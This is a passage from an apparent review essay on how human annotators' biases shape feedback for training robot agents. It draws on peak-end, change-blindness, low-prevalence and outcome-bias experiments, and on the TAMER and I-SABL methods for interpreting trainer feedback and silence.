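In episode A the robot is competent throughout. In episode B it is clumsy for three of the five minutes but makes one impressive catch and finishes neatly. Episode A scores 1.2 points higher under averaging, and B scores 1.5 points higher under the peak-end rule. If these scores were the utilities in a Bradley-Terry model, annotators who average would prefer A 77% of the time, and those who follow the peak-end rule would prefer B 82% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on the peak-end annotators' choices would learn to score a good catch and a neat finish above four or five minutes of sound work. However, researchers have also fitted reward models that allow for peak-end judgement.

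A real team would probably contain both kinds of annotator. If its members used each method of combining moments as often as the students with plain lists did, 64% would favour A (those who average or add) and 19% would favour B. With the proportions from the slotted list, 37% would favour A and 58% would favour B. The same two recordings could be ranked in opposite orders, depending on how annotators combine what they see.

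Applying the peak-end rule to agents also raises a problem that pain researchers rarely face. Pain varies only in how bad it is, so its peak is obviously the worst moment. In the cup episode from the first section, the peak could be the drop or the moment when the cup reaches the shelf. Anyone using the rule to predict annotators' ratings has to choose between them, and the two choices may lead to opposite predictions.

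A randomised trial provides cleaner evidence that endings matter somewhat. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) assigned 682 patients to either the usual procedure or one with a gentler finish, in which the tip of the instrument was kept still for up to three minutes before removal. This reduced pain in the final minutes from 2.5 to 1.7 on a ten-point scale, and patients later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 instead of 4.9. Average pain differed by only 0.2 points between the groups, which is probably too little to explain the difference in remembered discomfort. The improvement was modest, however, and across all patients, remembered pain correlated more closely with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44), final pain (0.33) or duration (0.10).

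So the ending had some influence of its own, although the average was the better single predictor. The evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence that they ignore everything between the peak and the end.

### When the effects weaken

Tully and Meyvis (2016) reproduced several results that seemed to show people giving endings extra weight, but found evidence that other processes were responsible. They conclude that a moment does not count for more simply because it comes last. A high rating for an episode that ends well may therefore reflect what the ending shows about the episode. In many robot tasks the last frames show whether the job is done, so an annotator who pays close attention to them is using the most informative part of the recording. That attention becomes a bias when the last frames show little about what the annotator is judging, such as whether the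 robot broke anything on the way.

Another explanation for the effects is memory. *Retrospective evaluations of sequences* (Poirier, Kusev and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the moments people recall most easily bias their overall ratings. In the first experiment, people rated how pleasant lists of words were, and their ratings depended on where in the list a negative item appeared and how accessible the negative information was. If memory explains the effects, annotators who rewind before scoring should show weaker effects than the live Playhouse users, who had to rely on memory. Replay is unlikely to remove the effects completely, though, since participants in the 1992 experiment neglected duration even with every number in front of them.

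The wording of the question also matters. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) compared momentary reports of well-being with later overall judgements in four samples from everyday life, with 1,889 people and 131,575 measurements. Peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence, but its size depended on whether the later question was global or more specific, and on whether the researchers counted a single moment, a day or a week as the peak or end. Annotation teams control their questions, so they could easily test the effect of wording, for example by comparing "How well did the robot do?" with "How carefully did the robot handle the objects?"

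The way an experience is displayed also affects whether people take its duration into account. Liersch and McKenzie showed some students the discomfort ratings as bar graphs, on an axis that always ran to 50 minutes. Longer experiences filled more of the graph, and duration neglect disappeared. When the researchers ended the axis where the experience ended, much of the neglect returned. Students seemed to be estimating how much of the graph the bars filled, which amounts to adding the ratings when the axis is fixed and averaging them when it is shortened. Most video players resemble the shortened axis, because the progress bar is as wide for a one-minute recording as for a ten-minute one. Future experiments could test whether a progress bar drawn to scale makes annotators take length into account.

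Splitting an experience into parts also brings overall ratings closer to the average. *On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000) explains this with a sequence of scores that rises from 4 to 9 (4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9). If people rated an experience halfway between its average score and its final score, they would give the rising sequence 7.75 and the same scores in falling order 5.25. If each sequence is split into three pairs, and the same rule is applied to each pair and the results averaged, the rising sequence gets 6.75 and the falling one 6.25. The gap shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5 because the order of the moments now counts only within each pair.

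In one experiment, 54 students listened to sequences of annoying sounds and rated each sequence from 0 to 100. The sequences contained the same total amount of noise in different orders. When the sound was continuous, students gave an average of 81 to sequences that ended by getting louder and 51 to those that ended by getting quieter. With five-second silences between the parts, the averages were 74 and 59, so the gap was half as large. A second experiment, in which 120 students watched simulated share portfolios rise and fall, produced the same pattern.

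In both experiments, some students also rated each moment as it happened, which is the part most relevant to event-based feedback. These live ratings had a similar effect to splitting the sequence. In the sound experiment, they narrowed the gap from about 28 points to 18. Ariely and Zauberman suggest that people who give live ratings divide the experience into parts for themselves. Hands and Avons found a similar effect with television pictures. The extra penalty for a bad ending disappeared when viewers rated the quality continuously.

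Marking events could work the same way. If so, an annotator who has just marked events in an episode would give a more balanced overall score than one who has only watched it, and a team that wants both kinds of feedback should collect the marks first. But live rating didn't weaken the preference for the longer trial in the cold-water experiment, where 69% of the students with a dial chose it, compared with 65% of those without one. An annotator's clicks are also much sparser than continuous ratings, and may divide the episode only at its most striking moments.

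### From overall ratings to single marks

People in all these experiments gave an overall judgement, and none of them was judging an artificial agent. The results therefore apply most directly to whole-episode scores and comparisons, though even there it is only a prediction that the same biases will appear. In the live evaluations of the Playhouse agents, a user who said yes or no after five minutes may have given too much weight to the last instruction. That would distort the measured success rate without affecting the event marks used in training.

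An annotator who marks a single moment does not have to combine several moments into one judgment. Someone who clicks on a falling cup is judging that cup, so the episode's length and ending need not affect the mark. Annotators may well mark the most intense moments most often, but that would reflect what they notice, which the peak-end experiments did not measure.

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that when people evaluate a long experience, they represent it by its transitions and singular moments, much as vision seems to describe objects by their edges and corners. If annotators represent recordings in this way, they should mark the moment when a robot opens a tap more readily than the minutes it leaves the tap running.

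The proposal concerns which parts of an episode people use to evaluate it, and Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that people forget the rest. They call duration neglect "an attentional phenomenon" because most of the cold-water students knew which trial was longer and still chose it. Only a slim majority, 17 of 32, identified the longer trial correctly, while six thought it was the shorter one and nine reported no difference. But the students' judgements of duration correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16).

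Liersch and McKenzie dispute the role of attention, at least when people have all the ratings in front of them. Their slotted list made the length of each experience more visible, yet students neglected duration about as much as they did with the plain list. They think people combine numbers in whichever way the display makes easiest. If the problem is attention, reminding annotators to consider how long a fault lasted might be enough, but if it is the effort of combining moments, they would need a display that does more of the combining for them.

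Neither remedy would be enough for event marks, because a click has no duration. In the cup example, the reward model gives the robot −0.8 for dropping the cup and +0.8 for picking it up, however long the cup lies on the floor. Only discounting makes a longer delay worse. With DeepMind's discount factor of 0.96 and ten steps per second, the drop and recovery together lower the robot's discounted return by 0.798 if the cup lies there for 15 seconds and by 0.800 if it lies there for three minutes.

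## Experiments on what observers notice and miss

The peak-end experiments deal with moments that people have already noticed. Event marks depend on an earlier step, because annotators can't mark a moment they missed. Psychologists have measured what people notice in films, photographs and simulated baggage scans. If annotators notice and miss things in the same way, their marks on a household robot would probably look like this:

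| Behaviour | Example | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift from the instruction | Told to dust a shelf, the robot gradually turns to rearranging the ornaments | None, or a late negative |
| Rare serious error | Once in a thousand tasks, it sets a plastic bowl on a hot stove | Often none |
| Omitted check | It runs a bath without testing the temperature | None |
| Harm prevented | It turns a pan handle away from the edge of the stove | None, or negative because nobody asked for it |
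| Steady upkeep | It keeps the stairs clear of toys all afternoon | None, or one positive at the start |
| Sound decision, bad luck | It takes the clear route, and the cat runs under its wheels | Negative |
| Reckless decision, good luck | It carries hot soup over a sleeping dog without spilling any | Positive |

These are all predictions.

### Where people divide a recording

The laboratory task most like event marking is event segmentation, which the psychologist Darren Newtson introduced in the 1970s. People watch a film and press a button whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins. They decide for themselves how long a unit is. In *Exogenous features versus prior experiences modulate different subregions of the right IPL*, viewers of one film pressed the button 140 times on average. Their totals varied (the standard deviation was 33.5), but they agreed well about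 where the boundaries were.

*PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* measured that agreement by dividing each film into one-second bins, calculating the proportion of viewers who pressed in each bin, and correlating each person's presses with those proportions. An annotation team could use the same score to find people who mark in unusual places.

Event Segmentation Theory, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues developed, offers a reason for the agreement. As *Development of Event Segmentation in Language and Cognition* summarises it, viewers keep a mental model of the current event and use it to predict what comes next. When the people, objects, goals or causes change, the predictions fail and viewers have to update the model. They experience that update as a boundary.

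All three positive marks in DeepMind's duck example fall at such points, when the solver picks up the duck, enters the bedroom and puts the duck down. If annotators mark recordings the way viewers segment them, their marks will cluster where the robot finishes something or changes its goal. Much of a recording may contain no such points. *Time-resolved aperiodic dynamics in event segmentation in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* used a frame-by-frame coding of *The Red Balloon*, a film of about half an hour, that covered nine kinds of change. Of 978 two-second intervals, 512 contained none of them. A robot that keeps the stairs clear all afternoon would produce even fewer changes.

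Segmentation also affects when observers mark events. *Fandom Biases Retrospective Judgments Not Perception* asked viewers of a football match to press as close as possible to the end of each unit. Annotators who do this by habit will click when a cup reaches the shelf, not during the firm grip that got it there.

The comparison is limited because viewers in these experiments mark changes without judging them. A dropped cup changes the situation abruptly, so viewers would probably mark it as readily as a completed task. The mistakes that might go unmarked are those that leave the scene looking much as the viewer expected.

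### Gradual changes

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed over 12 seconds. In the first experiment, an object such as a chimney faded in or out. In the second, an object changed colour. Participants knew to look for a change, and afterwards they clicked where they thought it had happened. Other groups saw the same changes happen instantly or during a quarter-second blank screen.

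| How the change happened | Found, object added or removed | Found, colour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Behind a brief blank screen | 57% | 41% |

Some of these successes were lucky guesses. People who saw only one picture from each pair guessed the change correctly 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours. Larger changes were no easier to find. The gradual changes were visible to anyone looking at the right spot, so Simons and colleagues attributed the misses to attention.

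Annotators have a harder task than viewers of these photographs because a robot's camera view moves constantly, whereas everything else in the photographs stayed still. But they don't need to remember how a shelf looked before to catch a robot drifting from dusting to rearranging, because they can compare what it is doing now with the instruction. The photograph experiments therefore apply more directly to slow physical changes, such as a sink filling up, than to drift from the assigned task. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, note that researchers have not studied slow change blindness extensively.

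The top row of the table suggests that annotators might notice more gradual physical changes if their software let them flip directly between two frames far apart in time, because the change would then look instant. This would work best with a fixed camera, since in a first-person view nearly everything differs between the two frames.

### Rare mistakes

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

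Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half the cases had cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news summary of the study, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the later session.

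The effect may grow as targets become even rarer. In a luggage-screening game, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. If a robot put plastic on a hot stove once in a thousand tasks, that error would also fall below 0.15%.

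All these searchers looked at still pictures and could move on when they thought a picture had no target. An annotator watches a moving scene and clicks only on seeing something. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, used a task much closer to the annotator's. Participants watched 24 letter-like shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, which was a T for some and an L for others. Each shape took about six seconds to cross. Participants found 37% of targets when one appeared in 10% of the six-second periods, and about 43% when one appeared in 40% of them.

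Rarity accounted for only a small part of the misses. People missed more than half of even the common targets, and they did better when the same shapes were still. They found targets mostly near the upper centre of the screen, which suggests that they watched one area and waited for targets to pass through it. If annotators do the same, they will miss more of what happens at the edges of the picture, where an open cupboard door often is.

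In a second experiment, participants searched for two letters at once, one common and one rare. This is closer to an annotator's task, since dropped objects and dangerous mistakes occur in the same recordings. With moving displays, participants found only 33% of the rare targets.

Some evidence suggests that annotators might escape the low-prevalence effect because nobody tells them after each click whether they were right. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments in which feedback produced or strengthened the effect. In one, people watching for road hazards showed it only when they received feedback. But Becker and colleagues found the effect without giving feedback about accuracy, so a lack of feedback can't be relied on to protect annotators. The effect also doesn't always occur. In *Visual Search of Experts in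 Medical Image Reading*, observers were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories. When one category became rarer and nobody corrected them, people widened it to include borderline cases. Annotators might do the same as an agent improves. With fewer dropped cups to mark, they could start to penalise a clumsy grip they would once have ignored. They would catch subtler faults, but negative marks would no longer mean the same thing in every round of annotation.

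### Things that don't happen

An omitted check gives the annotator nothing to see. People and animals have trouble learning from absences, and the standard demonstration is the *feature-positive effect*. Pigeons learn to tell two displays apart much better when a distinguishing mark, such as a black dot on a lighted key, appears on trials with food than when it appears on trials without food. In the second case, the bird has to learn that the missing dot means food. Newman, Wolff and Hearst extended the finding to human adults in 1980.

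Visual search has a similar asymmetry. People find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it. When they have to find the one plain circle among circles with lines, every extra circle slows them down. They seem to check the circles one by one, because the missing line doesn't draw their attention.

According to *Differential Functioning of Retrieval/Comparison Processing*, several experiments by Ronald Rensink found the same asymmetry for changes. People had much more difficulty detecting the absence of a change than its presence. If a robot waters nine plants out of ten, an observer has to notice the one that stayed the same to catch the omission.

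These results predict that annotators will miss omitted checks unless they already know which checks to expect. A person who always tests bathwater with a hand may notice at once when the robot doesn't, while someone who has never run a bath for a child probably won't. How often annotators notice omissions therefore depends heavily on who they are.

Prevented harm is even harder to notice, because the annotator has to imagine an accident that did not happen. The annotator can see the robot turn the pan handle inward but can't see the value of doing so. An annotator who took DeepMind's rule about irrelevant behaviour literally could even penalise the robot for making the stove safer.

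Steady upkeep presents both difficulties, because the annotator sees no change and the benefit is that something doesn't happen, such as someone tripping on the stairs. However, the experiments on absences used simple symbols and short trials, so they support predictions about a single missing action better than predictions about an afternoon of housework.

### Lapses during long monitoring

People who monitor a display for a long time tend to get worse at it, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It would matter for annotation because there is so much footage to watch. One full-time worker would need roughly 15 years to watch all the annotated Playhouse episodes once at normal speed.

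Lapses in attention may also explain many of the misses that researchers have attributed to rarity. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They conclude that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. If so, annotators are most likely to miss a competent agent's mistake after a long period without one, such as an hour.

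*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments appear briefly and vanish, whereas a medical scan stays in view until the reader moves on. A recording falls between the two because each moment passes but can be replayed. This gives annotators an advantage over a person on watch, but they will only go back if they realise that their attention has slipped.

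Extra tasks may not keep people alert. In Paavola and Moore's *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (2025), participants monitored a display of pulsing disks for a rare irregularity. Some also had an extra task, an idea taken from lifeguard training, in which they responded whenever a red circle flashed. This task narrowed the gap in detection between rare and common events, but only because people missed more of the common ones.

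### Judging decisions by their results

Even when annotators notice a decision, its outcome may affect how they mark it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students read about medical decisions and rate them from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a heart operation that should relieve a man's pain and extend his life by five years, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although the physician had the same information both times.

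Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, yet still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. The bias also appeared in a later experiment with money, where a fair roulette wheel determined the results, so no one could suspect the decision-maker of having extra knowledge.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it shouldn't also gave higher ratings on average after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Neither team included a group that never learned the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

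Salience may partly explain outcome bias. Baron and Hershey suggest that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. In their second experiment, 41 people rated the importance of such arguments. A good outcome made the arguments for surgery seem more important when a physician had chosen it. When patients had chosen the surgery, or the decision was about diagnostic tests, the outcome still biased ratings of the decision but did not reliably change how important the arguments seemed.

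Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes sensible. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and an annotator seldom knows what a robot's sensors detected. Reinforcement learning also averages over many episodes, so if annotators marked every outcome in proportion to the harm or good it did, luck would average out and the agent would learn which decisions work best on average.

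Outcome bias could be dangerous, though, because a negative click doesn't show how severe the harm was. Suppose carrying soup over the dog ends badly once in a hundred attempts. Annotators who judge by results would give the robot 99 positive marks and one negative mark, however badly the dog was scalded. A sound decision that ended badly through bad luck would do less damage to training, because the robot would earn positive marks most of the other times it took the clear route.

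The money experiment also suggests a way to help annotators recognise harm prevented. In one case, a man chooses a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. People give more credit for caution when they can see what it avoided. With a simulated robot, a team could rerun the scene with the pan handle left sticking out and show annotators what happened. The result of a single rerun could be due to luck, so the team would need to run many and show how often an accident followed.

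Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people showed less outcome bias after the researchers drew attention to the decision-maker's intentions. Annotation software could go further by pausing before it shows the result and asking annotators to judge the decision.

### Rewinding, instructions and extra annotators

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) provides the best evidence for letting people correct their answers. Twenty people searched pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food for an occasional tool, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When tools appeared in only 2% of pictures, the group that could reverse answers initially missed 27% of the tools, but corrections reduced this to 10%. The group that couldn't missed 31%.

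Fleck and Mitroff conclude that many of the misses were slips of action, in which people had seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. Annotators don't press a button to say that nothing happened, so they make fewer slips of this kind. Becker's participants, who also had no such button for moving displays, still missed most rare targets. Rewinding should therefore help annotators who realise a second too late that they saw something, but it can't help those who never suspected a mistake. The radiologists in normal practice could also look again before moving on, and they missed 30% of the cancers.

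Observers also miss things because they aren't looking for them, and better instructions address this cause. Radiologists use the term "incidental finding" for something important that they weren't looking for, such as a broken rib on a scan for pneumonia. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, developed laboratory searches to study why people overlook such things. Naming a side effect in the instructions, as DeepMind did with objects knocked over, at least lets observers know to look for it. But naming it is not enough when the side effect is rare, since the luggage-game players had a list of illegal items and still missed most of the rarest ones.

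Rewarding some targets more than others may help observers notice rare ones. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal, although frequency still influenced the search more than reward did. A team could also require an answer about each hazard. DeepMind's annotators had to mark every utterance, and a similar rule could make them state at the end of each episode whether the stove was off and the cupboards were shut. This would prompt them to check for actions left undone, though none of these experiments tested such a checklist.

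*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments in which Wolfe's team tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection trained people to expect more targets by showing them short bursts of pictures with many targets, with feedback on each answer. It also increased false alarms. An annotation team could copy it by occasionally giving annotators batches of recordings full of planted mistakes, but would then have to check whether the annotators had started marking harmless behaviour as wrong.

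Several annotators working independently should catch more mistakes than one annotator would. If three people each have a 37% chance of noticing a mistake, as with the rare moving letters, and their misses are unrelated, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will mark it. Whether misses are unrelated depends on the mistake. In the simple letter searches in *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025), missing a target once barely affected the chance of missing it again in the same display. But in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed some targets on both viewings almost twice as often as chance would predict (12.8% against 6.8%). Annotators are likely to share some misses too, because a cupboard door at the edge of the frame is probably hard for all of them to notice.

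How a team combines its annotators' marks can also cancel the benefit. With the same three people, keeping only marks made by a majority would retain the mistake 31% of the time, which is worse than using one annotator. For the open door, which a single annotator marks 5% of the time, keeping every mark would raise the rate to 14%, while a majority rule would cut it to 0.7%. Majority voting works well when everyone answers the same question, as when Du and colleagues asked raters whether a task had succeeded, but when annotators choose which events to mark, it mostly removes the events that are hardest to notice.

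## Experiments with people who train learning agents

People can also notice an event and choose not to give feedback on it. Some trainers reward an agent's successes but don't punish its mistakes, while others give feedback mainly on mistakes. Some give a reward to encourage an action the agent hasn't taken yet. Researchers have studied these habits mostly by asking volunteers to train simple agents live, with one button for reward and another for punishment. The experiments are still useful, even though the agents now look primitive, because they studied how people give feedback.

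### How TAMER learns from a trainer

TAMER, the 2009 framework from the first section, gives the agent a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback its trainer would give for taking action a in situation s. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would also add up the rewards it expects later, but a TAMER agent considers only the trainer's next response. Knox and Stone rely on the trainer to take an action's later consequences into account when giving feedback.

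An agent that always picks the action with the highest predicted feedback doesn't experiment on its own, so the trainer has to make it try new actions. Repeatedly punishing one action lowers its predicted feedback until another action's is higher, and the agent then tries that one. Knox and Stone note that this isn't enough if there are actions the trainer doesn't know about or can't value. For example, if a trainer never punishes a robot for leaving a cupboard open, the robot may never try closing it.

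Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. None of the methods Knox and Stone compared them with had cleared more than five by then. The best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. TAMER doesn't learn from the absence of feedback, so the agents kept playing as they had learned to.

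### Which action was the press about?

The Tetris agents placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement before the next. In Knox and Stone's other task, Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one of them. The agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for trainers to judge each one, so Knox and Stone spread the feedback from each button press over several recent steps.

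They start with a probability distribution for how long trainers take to respond. For Mountain Car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, and ruled out shorter and longer ones. The credit for a step is the probability that the press was about that step, which is the share of the distribution that falls within it. If the trainer presses just as a new step begins, the credits are:

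| When the step took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 second window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| Earlier | none | 0 |

TAMER then weights its predictions for these steps by their credits and compares the total with the value of the press. If it predicted feedback of 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the three steps that share the credit, most recent first, the weighted total is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2. A reward press counts as +1, so the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.1 and a separate entry in the model for each step, the three predictions rise by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03.

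If the press was about only one action, as the method assumes, two of these steps got credit they didn't deserve. This error should matter less over many presses, because the action the trainer has in mind keeps getting credit while the actions around it vary.

The method corrects for the trainer's reaction time, but not for delays in noticing something. If a trainer spots the open cupboard ten seconds after the robot has walked away from it and presses the punishment button, the method applies the punishment to whatever the robot did in the last 0.6 seconds, which may have been carrying the cup carefully. Knox and Stone leave tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results to future work.

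Trainers can also press too early. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) asked people to teach a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen, and found that the trainers used the reward signal to guide the robot's next action as well as to judge its last one. If a trainer presses reward as the robot turns towards the right cupboard, hoping it will open the door, TAMER credits what the robot was doing a moment earlier, which may have been standing still.

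Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that people could guide it, and a second study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) report in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a separate button for motivating the learner also helped, because people then used the evaluation buttons less for encouragement. Punishment can be ambiguous too. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal describe negative feedback as concerning both what the agent has done and what it should do next. For example, a trainer who punishes a robot for putting a cup in the wrong place may also want it to pick the cup up again.

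### What trainers mean by silence

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds a rat approached from one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The dog's mistakes were easy to see, so when trainers did nothing, it was probably by choice more often than by oversight.

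The researchers sorted 227 training sessions by what the trainer did more than half of the time:

| Strategy | After a correct action | After a mistake | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Feedback | Silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Feedback | Feedback | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Feedback | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

In 128 of the sessions, the trainer did not respond to most mistakes. These proportions depend heavily on who the trainers are. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from online dog-training groups, and dog trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. When they ran the task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 86% of 519 sessions were balanced and only 11% were reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made little difference.

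Paid annotators may be more like these workers than like dog trainers. But the workers earned a bonus if the agent learned well, which gave them a reason to respond to everything. The 519 sessions also exclude any in which the agent got less than half of the task right.

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer's strategy with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after a fraction μ₊ of the actions they judge correct, and stays silent after a fraction μ₋ of those they judge incorrect. The probability of silence is then:

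P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after an incorrect action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

For example, a reward-focused trainer might misjudge 5% of actions and stay silent after 10% of those they judge correct and 90% of those they judge incorrect. Silence then follows a correct action with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and an incorrect one with probability 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the chance that it was right is 14% after silence. With a trainer who mostly responds to mistakes, and so has the two silence rates reversed, the chance is 86%. A balanced trainer is silent equally often after correct and incorrect actions, so their silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

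How to interpret a trainer's silence also depends on how good the agent already is. If 90% of its actions are correct and the reward-focused trainer stays silent, there is still a 59% chance that the latest action was correct.

### Learning the trainer's strategy

A trainer's strategy is seldom known in advance, so Loftin and colleagues designed I-SABL to infer it during training. I-SABL uses explicit feedback to learn which actions are correct in some situations, then checks how often the trainer was silent after correct and incorrect actions in those situations. It uses these frequencies to interpret silence in other situations. In a study where most sessions were reward-focused, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, a version that assumed a balanced trainer and so learned nothing from silence.

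The researchers also tested the algorithms on simulated trainers, in a grid world with 192 possible target behaviours. The table shows the average number of steps each one took to identify the right behaviour:

| Simulated trainer | Infers the strategy | Assumes balanced | Assumes reward-focused | Assumes punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs |
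| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | failed in most runs | 51 |

Agents that inferred the trainer's strategy learned in less than half the time of agents that ignored silence when the trainer was not balanced, and were not noticeably slower when the trainer was balanced. Agents that assumed the opposite strategy did far worse than those that ignored silence, because they treated every unpunished mistake as approval, or every unrewarded success as criticism. However, these simulated trainers followed the algorithm's own model exactly, and real trainers don't. In the first study with volunteers, the trainer switched from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one halfway through about 7% of sessions.

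A more serious problem for event marks is that the model has a single silence rate for all mistakes. A trainer might punish dropped cups and other obvious errors 90% of the time, rarely reward anything, and notice an open cupboard only 5% of the time. I-SABL would learn from the obvious errors that silence usually means approval. If the trainer said nothing about the cupboard, it would estimate an 86% chance that leaving it open was right, given equal odds beforehand. But this trainer is silent after 95% of open cupboards and 86% of correct actions, so the actual chance is about 48%. Inferring a trainer's strategy helps when the trainer chose to stay silent, but it can make a learner overconfident when the trainer didn't notice the mistake.

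### Telling people what silence will mean

Researchers can also decide what silence means and tell people before they start. Cederborg and colleagues tried this with 26 volunteers, who judged five-minute videos of Pac-Man. Pac-Man paused after each move, and the volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They were silent 30% of the time on average. Each volunteer first judged two videos without being told what silence meant. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as a sign it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they looked new.

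The researchers used each set of judgements to help an agent learn, and averaged its game scores over 1,000 games:

| Source of the judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| A program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People, silence unexplained | 462 | 413 |
| People, silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

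People gave more useful judgements than the program, probably because the program marked any departure from its own strategy as bad, even if the departure also led to a win. Telling people that silence meant approval made their judgements less useful. The paper reports narrow margins of error for these scores, but it treats 30 learning runs based on one person's judgements as 30 independent samples. With only 13 people in each of the last two groups, the difference between them is less certain than those margins suggest.

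DeepMind's annotators had to mark progress as well as mistakes, so a blank in the Playhouse data meant neither approval nor criticism.

The reading of silence matters both when a trainer stops rewarding something the agent has mastered and when they never notice a fault:

| Reading of silence | Trainer stops rewarding a mastered action | Trainer never notices the open door |
|---|---|---|
| No information (TAMER in 2009) | The agent keeps its old prediction | Nothing is learned directly about the door |
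| Feedback of zero | The action's value drifts back towards neutral | Leaving it open becomes neutral |
| No change in utility (DeepMind's loss) | The action appears to make no progress | Leaving it open appears harmless |
| A message that depends on the trainer (I-SABL) | Approval or criticism, depending on the strategy | The same, even though the trainer sent no message |

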